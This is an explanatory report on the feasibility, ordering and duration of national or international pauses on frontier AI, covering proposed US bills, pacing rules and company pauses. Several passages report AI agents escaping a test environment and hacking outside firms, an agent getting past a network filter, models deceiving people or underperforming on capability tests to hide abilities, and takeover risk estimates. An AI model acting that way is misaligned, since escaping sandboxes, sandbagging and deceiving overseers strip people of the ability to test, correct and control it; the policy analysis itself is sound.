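# Pausing frontier AI at home or by international agreement: feasibility, order and duration

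## What would an AI pause stop, and who would have to agree?

An AI pause is a temporary halt to making frontier AI more capable. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose systems, including those that a company uses only internally. A handful of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, lead in building them, and Chinese companies follow. A government worried about where this is heading can order its own companies to stop, or seek an agreement under which rival governments stop theirs too. It can also pursue one as a step toward the other. Campaigners and their critics often have different options in mind, and different ideas of what exactly would stop.

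### Training, inference and automated research

Companies train a model by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations over data and adjusting the model as they go. Pre-training, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large dataset, takes the most money and time. The total number of operations, called training compute, is a convenient basis for a legal threshold because a company can estimate it before anyone has tested what the finished model can do. The campaign group PauseAI (2024), for instance, proposed to forbid three things unless developers can guarantee safety: training runs above 10^25 operations, models with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and anything likely to outperform GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023. A fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. One set at GPT-4's level would now cover new models well behind the frontier,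 which is much more than most people expect a "pause" to stop.

The usual proposals would still allow inference, which is running a finished model to answer users' requests, so existing chatbots and coding assistants would keep working. Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday would build the distinction between training and inference into hardware. In a November 2026 Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday described a pause of perhaps ten years in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs.

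In practice, a company could use inference to get around a limit on training. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes how a company could have an outside firm run a model on many problems, grade the attempts and send them back as training material. Everything before the last step is inference. The group therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Even under a rule that 100% of a company's computing must serve outside customers, the company could stockpile data beforehand, and its engineers would keep finding ways to run its existing models more efficiently.

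The date of a pause matters because companies now use AI to do AI research. If AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement), each gain speeds up the next, and a month late in the process may bring far more progress than a month early on. The AI Futures Project wants aggressive slowing to begin at roughly the Automated Coder, its name for AI that fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone run from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start slowing aggressively today. Slowing late gives more time when the risk is highest and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. But a government that waits may change its mind, or may recognize the milestone only after companies have passed more dangerous ones. The date matters less if automated research speeds up progress only modestly.

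### Measures that resemble a pause

Pacing means slowing the rise of frontier capabilities without stopping it. For example, the AI Futures Project would make companies use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. It regards a full pause as a stopgap until rules like these are ready.

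A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would cover a system that does not yet exist and may not stop today's training runs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for such a ban in October 2025. More than 50,000 people have signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. An American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is named after the same idea.

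Release delays take effect after a model has been trained. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls stopped access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because of capabilities officials found in the model. Neither step necessarily slows research, since a company's staff can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

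Anthropic came closer to a pause in November 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed pre-training of the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security. He acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the lost time.

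Limits on data centers act more slowly. A ban on new construction caps the computing power companies will have in a few years, but the owners of chips already in place can keep using them to train whatever they choose.

### The routes to a pause

The number of parties who must agree runs from one to nearly everyone, depending on the route.

- In a unilateral pause one country stops whatever others do. Hardly anyone defends this as a lasting policy, but Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a limited version in which training resumes if nobody follows.
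- In a conditional pause a country or company commits itself to stop once named others do. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests in early 2026, wants company leaders to make that commitment first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.
- In a mutual pause rivals stop together under agreed terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, favors this route, and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented a treaty for it.
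- A government can also begin at home and widen the arrangement later. The AI Futures Project now suggests this order, although its own earlier scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 against any pause. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus.

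"Conditional" has a second meaning in this literature. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, countries sign a treaty in advance, and the pause begins when AI safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable. A commitment of Krueger's kind, by contrast, takes effect when other parties act.

### From six months to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 researchers and technologists, asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not calling for a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. Few labs besides OpenAI were then close enough to GPT-4 for the pause to affect them.

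Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing among researchers, forecasters and activists who all thought AI dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that many of the participants had signed the letter but none would argue for a plain six-month pause. Most people, Alexander wrote, expected the labs to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so companies could jump ahead all at once when it ended, a problem known as compute overhang. And if only America or only the more careful companies stopped, the others would gain ground without any benefit in return.

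The participants roughly agreed on what a serious pause would look like. Governments would forbid models above some level of training compute, monitor powerful chips at home, and deny chips to countries that did not join. Beyond that, the participants disagreed. Some wanted to wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, then pause for as long as their lead allowed. In Alexander's example, a West two years ahead of China would stop for just under two years. A single leading lab could do this without anyone else's agreement, but it would have to know how near the danger is and how large its lead is, and it may know neither. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen preferred a pause that lasts until a regulator is in place. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which makes most sense if advanced systems could deceive a regulator or do harm even during testing.

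Belrose opposed any pause largely because of who would continue the work. She predicted that the least cautious researchers would move to labs in countries without a pause, that illegal labs would rent computing power abroad, and that safety research would need government approval. Matthew Barnett worried about how long a pause would last. He argued that temporary moratoria tend to become permanent, and that an indefinite pause would either end in a sudden burst of progress or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue.

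After the debate, Manheim thought that many opponents had argued against something supporters weren't proposing. He also concluded that the two camps differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values, with people who expected AI to turn out safe opposing a pause. If he is right, better evidence about AI should persuade people more than moral argument does. The debate produced little such evidence, and according to Alexander, most participants posted their case without engaging further.

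The next large appeal came from inside the companies. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington for a way to slow AI. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

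The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. As The Decoder pointed out, they wanted the ability to slow development but did not call for a stop or a pause. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. According to a tally based on LinkedIn headcounts, reproduced in the commentator TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior staff signed at much higher rates.

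Not all of these signatories support a pause. One from OpenAI wrote that he was not in favor of stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, could imagine an urgent need for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The wording is vague enough to fit all these views. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works for a halt, criticized that vagueness. In his view, phrases such as "strengthen oversight" make the problem sound solvable by ordinary means. TheZvi defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures.

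### What do the campaigners want?

Opponents of a pause usually argue against America stopping alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a mock dialogue from March 2026, Alexander has an exasperated supporter say that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". Alexander quotes PauseAI, Krueger's sequence of conditional steps, and Yudkowsky's hope that enough major powers will say they are willing to stop that none would lose by doing so.

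His quotation from PauseAI is accurate. PauseAI's *FAQ* says the group is "primarily asking for an international pause", under a treaty that China would also sign. But a forum commenter quoted a different sentence from the same site: "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now." That sentence appears in PauseAI's October 2024 proposal, which singles out the United States and even California, and it remains in the February 2025 revision (PauseAI, 2025). The lines that follow qualify it considerably. PauseAI says it cannot expect countries or companies to give up a competitive advantage "for a long time" while others carry on, so it wants a global pause. The head of PauseAI US, a separate organization, replied to the commenter that every actor has a moral duty to stop advancing dangerous capabilities whatever the others do, and added a personal view that a unilateral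 pause would be safer than none.

PauseAI's 2026 wording leans further toward the treaty. Its March charter (PauseAI 2026) calls for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, and an April revision of its proposal (PauseAI 2026) repeats that countries will not hold back alone for long. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, agree outright in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that "pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer". So Alexander is right about the group's main demand. He goes too far if he means that campaigners would object to one country moving first, because PauseAI has urged exactly that, while doubting that it could last. Protesters' demands are less clear. At a London march in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, one protester wanted an "immediate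 moratorium" on training larger systems and another wanted both a pause now and international regulation.

By that time Alexander was arguing against people who want unilateral stops. He called their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that worried companies should stop, worried employees should quit, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects China to race on. He thought a consensus for this was forming among effective altruists and rationalists. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, TheZvi denied that any such consensus exists and said few people hold the full position.

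Irving objected on other grounds. He has in mind a company that announces it has stopped frontier training, defines the stop to suit its own teams, moves people to safety and product work, and starts training again if no one follows. He argues that a conditional pledge is not obviously easier to get, because the company must promise to act later on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies seldom act on such evidence. The argument applies only partly to countries, because a company can decide on its own to restart training, whereas a government that has passed a law must find the votes to repeal it. Still, Alexander's main complaint, that advocates of SURA have no plan in case the race continues, does not apply to Irving's version.

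## How could one government halt frontier AI at home?

The bluntest method is a law that forbids training above a certain size, and the US Congress is considering one. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026 (S. 5493). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version the next day (H.R. 10538). Both bills are in committee and are unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced" AI, and the pause would have the more immediate effect.

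### What the Act would forbid

The Standard reports that the House bill generally treats an AI system as advanced if its developer used at least 10^25 operations to train it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many, 2 x 10^25, to train GPT-4, which is more than three years old.

Any company near the frontier would cross a threshold of 10^25 operations almost at once, and so would many companies well behind it. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If a training run gets 40% of that, 10^25 operations take about 290,000 chip-days, which is 29 days on 10,000 chips or three days on 100,000. A 2025 Senate bill, described in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, five times the compute used to train GPT-4.

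During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. Existing chatbots could presumably keep running, but their owners could not change them. Read literally, the rule would also apply to a hospital or start-up that fine-tunes someone else's large model. Research on models below the threshold could continue, and companies could use what they learn once the pause ends. The new regulator's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. Until there is a secretary, the threshold would presumably stay at 10^25 operations, even as better methods make it possible to train more capable models with the same amount of computation.

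Safety repairs are a harder case because companies often make them by training the model a little more, for instance so that it refuses a dangerous kind of request, and the pause as The Standard describes it would forbid that. But the sponsors evidently expect some repairs. In their press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they say the new regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The regulator could also order a company to modify a system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

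All of this requires a working regulator. Neither the release nor the press accounts mention an exemption for a company that finds a dangerous flaw before the regulator is operating and wants to retrain a model already in public use. The company could withdraw the model, or perhaps screen requests with separate software. If Congress wants to let companies do more, the Act should say so.

The permanent ban has a different problem, which is how to define superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary of the bill, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say current models already qualify. The later press release uses a narrower definition, AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also include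 systems capable of disempowering humanity.

The Act would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But chatbots already deceive people in some tests. Unless the regulator sets a threshold for deception, this clause could affect existing products more than the pause would.

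Under Sen. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside any company, could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could forfeit its intellectual property and lose its authorization to operate, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The 2025 Senate bill relies on fines of at least $1 million a day. A large company might simply pay the minimum of $365 million a year, since the industry is, by the sponsors' account, investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Executives would be much less willing to risk prison.

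### When the Act's pause would end

The Act sets no end date for the pause, which would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Developers would then submit plans before building an advanced system and would need the department's approval before releasing it.

So the length of the pause would depend on hiring, Senate confirmations, rulemaking and probably lawsuits. New regulators can take a long time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate confirmed its first director only in July 2013. Under the Act, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. A president who wanted to end it would first have to build a regulator he might dislike, though he could staff it quickly and have it write weak rules.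 The 2025 bill avoids much of this delay by giving the work to the Department of Energy, which would have 90 days to set up a testing program. But the bill provides only for testing, not for a general halt.

The Act would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, coordinating with allies and using export controls, and the new department would have to work with the State Department on the agreements. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that Casar wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China" alongside the pause. But on the reported terms the pause would be unilateral, since neither its start nor its end would depend on a treaty. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to it for that reason.

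### Four rules for the companies' chips

The Act regulates the size of training runs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed regulating mainly how companies use the chips and models they already have. The project lists four options, from easiest to most demanding, and suggests that a government adopt them roughly in that order but choose between the second and third.

**All computing to outside customers.** Under the first option, every chip either serves outside customers or stands idle, so companies can no longer train frontier models. Inspectors only have to check whether the work on the chips really comes from customers. The AI Futures Project thinks that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers may be enough if the penalties are harsh, but it would prefer independent or government auditors with the access of a privileged employee. Auditors can do little about the two leaks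 already mentioned, because companies can stockpile training data before the rule takes effect and efficiency gains need hardly any computing.

This option also stops safety research that needs a lot of chips. The group would like to allow that research but doubts that a regulator could tell it apart from capabilities work, because most projects involve both and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does.

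**Minimum shares.** The second option addresses that difficulty by requiring publication. Besides meeting the 70% and 25% minimums, companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and, with limited exceptions, the code. Auditors would check whether the company had published the work and would not need to judge its purpose. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would pay for the computing and give the findings to its competitors.

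Researchers may avoid using the company's best code in experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety work less informative about the systems that matter. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, approve some exceptions in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditors for further redactions. It would raise the share once the arrangement was producing safety results without much progress in capabilities.

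Even then, the published safety work would advance capabilities somewhat. In its modeling, the group assumes that this work contributes as much as another 5% of computing would, so the effective share for capabilities is 10% rather than the nominal 5%. A fixed percentage also allows twice as much computing for capabilities if a company doubles its stock of chips. The group therefore proposes measuring the capabilities of internal models regularly and tightening the shares if capabilities rise too fast. Companies could make their models underperform on the tests, but the group expects auditors to catch this, for instance by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks to see what they can really do.

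**Only older models in AI research.** The third option restricts which models may help build new ones, without limiting computing. Companies could use a model for AI research only some time after it finished training, perhaps nine months. A model that finished in January could be released to the public in February but could not work on its successor until October. People outside the company would then have used it for months before it had any chance to sabotage research or shape the next model's goals.

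The rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. By the group's estimate, it would allow faster progress than the minimum shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development might accept the rule because they would expect it to restrict developers very little. But human researchers could keep training new models with all their computing power, so the rule on its own falls far short of a pause.

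It also needs more intrusive auditing. Auditors have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether the work counts as AI research, which is easy for a training script but harder for a general programming tool that half the company uses. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be sensible, but companies could pass off ordinary research as any of the three. The group would drop the exceptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

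The last option is **a cap on risk** itself, which the other three options limit only through proxies. Several independent assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate how much existential risk a company's operations will create over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a ceiling. A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. It would also have a reason to use a safer but less efficient design, or to withdraw a model caught misbehaving. The compute rules don't reward either choice.

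The group illustrates the ceiling with a hypothetical example. At full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to get from the Automated Coder to dominating top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could lower that chance to about 40% while America stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group says, that means roughly 1% risk per company per month.

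The calculation holds if the period stays at 18 months, when the three companies' combined risk comes to about 42%. But the rule is meant to lengthen the period, and at the same monthly ceiling the total would reach about 60% over 30 months. A regulator would have to lower the monthly ceiling as the slowdown went on, to a little under 0.6% in this case, or set a risk budget for the whole period. The group does expect the ceiling to vary over time, with less of the risk falling in the early months.

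The larger weakness is that the estimates are judgments. Companies will press the assessors for low numbers, and a hostile government could use a high number against a company it dislikes. A compute rule that applies equally to everyone is harder to misuse in this way. There is also no established body of assessors who make such estimates yet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published a report on risks at frontier companies, but it contains no quantitative estimates of this kind.

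### Amodei's shorter wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. His outline for legislation still overlaps with the AI Futures Project's. It calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

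His proposals that month included a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's nine-month delay is about three to four and a half times as long. If a law applied the shorter wait to the use of new models in AI research, a company could use a new model to develop its successor within about three months. That may be enough time to test the model and fix any problems found, but it would do much less to slow research that depends on having the newest model.

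The two proposals agree most on auditing. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the administration and leading companies, calls for similar steps. Any of the AI Futures Project's options would be easier to enforce if embedded evaluators were already in place.

### What a president could order without Congress

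Trump argued on September 14 that the government already has sufficient authority over AI companies. The AI Futures Project takes a similar view for very different reasons. It believes Washington could require companies to slow down today with little preparation, though it says some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. It does not analyze the legal basis for that belief, and whether the government has the authority it needs depends on the step.

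| Step | Could a president act alone? |
|---|---|
| Restrict foreign access to a particular model | Yes, through export controls |
| Test models before release | Yes, as long as companies cooperate |
| Redirect chips to other uses | Perhaps, under the Defense Production Act |
| Order every company to stop training | Doubtful without a new law |
| Compel continuing audits inside companies | Probably needs Congress |
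| Create a new department, licensing system or prison terms | Needs Congress |

The best recent example is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, which imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration did not have to wait for Congress, and a leading company temporarily lost the use of its newest products. Such an order can clearly interrupt the deployment of a particular model.

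It is much less clear that export controls could stop research. They govern who may receive a technology, and an American company that keeps a model on its own servers for its American staff exports nothing. But showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident. A broad order could therefore keep many researchers away from the models they work on. That would slow a company down, perhaps badly, but the rest of its staff could continue.

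The Defense Production Act lets a president direct industrial resources toward national defense. The AI Futures Project mentions it as a way to influence the supply of computing power, and in principle a president could use it to claim chips for other work. Using it to keep chips away from training altogether would stretch the law's purpose, and companies would certainly sue. In the best-known precedent, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. A president who ordered a general halt to private AI research would face the same objection, and far more money would be at stake.

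Members of both parties seem to think that the government needs clearer powers even for emergencies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's models hacked another company. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The bill targets particular models that have become dangerous, so it may not allow a standing halt to all frontier training.

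The administration's current policy favors voluntary cooperation over compulsion. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. A later president could revoke an executive order in a day, but that would not supply the missing legal authority.

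The AI Futures Project thinks state governments, or an agreement among the companies, might be enough for some of its options. An agreement would be quicker than a statute, but competitors that agree to limit what they produce risk an antitrust case, so the companies would want some assurance from the government first. Legislation looks like the only secure basis for a halt that covers every American company and lasts for months. A president acting alone could probably halt named models for a few weeks, and anything more would depend on what the companies agreed to do voluntarily.

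### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that, after the July break-ins, the company began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days later, the company began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

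The second halt was broader. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, as the Press Trust of India reported, said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The company gave no date for restarting. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

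Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning work for several weeks in the summer of 2026, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In November it announced a delay of at least six weeks, which goes further because it affects the pre-training of a flagship model.

The incident at OpenAI did not make its rivals hold back finished products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days later, on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Both companies must have done most of the training before OpenAI stopped, so the launches are not evidence that anyone sped up to take advantage.

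On September 3, Sanders's office complained that none of the companies that had promised to halt if their technology became unsafe had taken "meaningful steps" to do so. The complaint was too sweeping, because OpenAI had by then completed a two-week pause. But the pause covered only part of the work, and a major release followed within days, so Sanders could fairly reply that most people would not call it halting development.

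These episodes answer the practical objection that a modern AI company is too complicated to stop. OpenAI stopped large parts of its training at short notice and restarted some of it within weeks. The episodes are much weaker evidence about a national pause, because each company chose which work to stop, decided when it was safe to resume, and was the main source of information about whether it had stopped. A company has little reason to cheat on terms it set itself. A national pause would bind companies that never wanted one, for a period they could not control, and the hard part would be catching those that carried on.

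A national pause is easier in one respect than company pauses make it look. When OpenAI stops alone, its customers and researchers can move to Anthropic or Google, so every week of the pause hurts it. If all American companies had to stop together, none could gain on the others, and executives who would never pause alone might accept a rule that also held back their closest competitors. Foreign companies could still continue, and nothing OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026 tested how much ground a whole country would lose to foreign competitors.

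## Could a national pause survive domestic politics?

The rules that make a pause hard to pass in the United States would also make it hard to repeal. Passing or repealing a law normally takes a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027, but Trump remains president until January 2029. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that, in an interview published the day before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. He added that "at some point we'll probably make deals."

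Even if every Democrat voted for a pause, it would need Republican help:

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four Republican senators would be enough only if the president were willing to sign, and Trump has given no indication that he is. He calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", and in September he told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams reported. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, was happy for companies to slow themselves down, but he said "we cannot have a moratorium" because America would lose its edge to China (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*,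 2026).

The administration's alternative is the White House accord of September 29, which Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI describes it as largely voluntary, with internal and external auditors assessing safety, and says it does not rule out later regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (September 2026), but no court can enforce it. None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may train new models. The accord could help a later pause by getting auditors into the companies, but for now it gives opponents of legislation a reason to wait.

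Many Democrats don't want to slow AI either. On October 8, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told a conference that slowing AI was not viable, MeriTalk reported. But both wanted the government to be able to shut down a dangerous system. Guthrie opposed a moratorium because "China's not going to stop." Lieu's view has mattered more since November 18, when House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post.

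Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower than a pause. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's July breach, which came just before the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, and her Republican partner has not yet agreed to the changes.

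A few new members of Congress want to go further. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan, called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Ro Khanna plans a bill to block models capable of self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure advertising campaign for a halt to all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear-freeze movement of the 1980s.

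They are still a minority, and the Democrats have not even agreed on who should write an AI bill. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI committee because it would take over part of their work. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings will come first and that chip export controls and children's online safety have the best chance of becoming law.

Supporters have two ways around a veto threat. One is to attach AI rules to a bill the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill. Lawmakers are trying this with chip exports, which both parties want to restrict, but a pause has no comparable support. The other is to wait for a crisis, when the parties are most likely to cooperate (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But the summer's break-ins produced several bills and no law. Getting a pause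 through Congress before 2029 would probably take something much worse. An emergency power to stop particular models is far more likely to pass.

### What do voters want?

In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In an October survey that National Law Review cites, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation. Neither result shows support for a halt, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want more testing.

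Two 2025 polls asked more directly about the trade-off. Gallup surveyed just over 3,000 adults that spring. About 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In the autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults about superhuman AI, and 64% said nobody should build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for a ban, and its figure combines two quite different answers. The question also concerns a future system, so the result is better evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence than for a pause in today's training.

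None of these questions was about whether America should stop while China continues. Gallup's survey hints at how much that could matter, because nearly four in five respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both safety rules and an American lead. People can comfortably want both until a unilateral pause forces them to choose.

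A 2024 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between caution and racing to be first, and three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution. But the poll described caution as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose it for national security reasons. Support for stopping American research while Chinese research continued would probably be much lower. Guthrie and Johnson both brought up China as soon as they discussed a moratorium, and opponents of an actual bill would surely do the same.

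### Votes against data centers

Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers in November, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. These results don't necessarily show support for a pause. The exit poll combined AI with data centers and, as reported, did not establish what voters wanted done about either. People who vote against a local data center are often concerned about electricity bills, water or noise, and may have no opinion about frontier models. The company can also build in another county.

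Congress can also satisfy many of these voters without restricting AI research. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. No proposal to pause frontier AI has nearly as much support.

The two causes overlap, as Lawrence's campaign in Michigan showed. An alliance could help a pause pass, but it could also make the pause harder to end. A safety campaigner might accept new training runs once researchers can control the systems, but a neighbor who objects to the noise would have no reason to change his mind.

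### Who would pay for a pause?

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous stock market debut, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. At the end of the first day the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, by the figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), or about $1.3 trillion counting only shares already outstanding.

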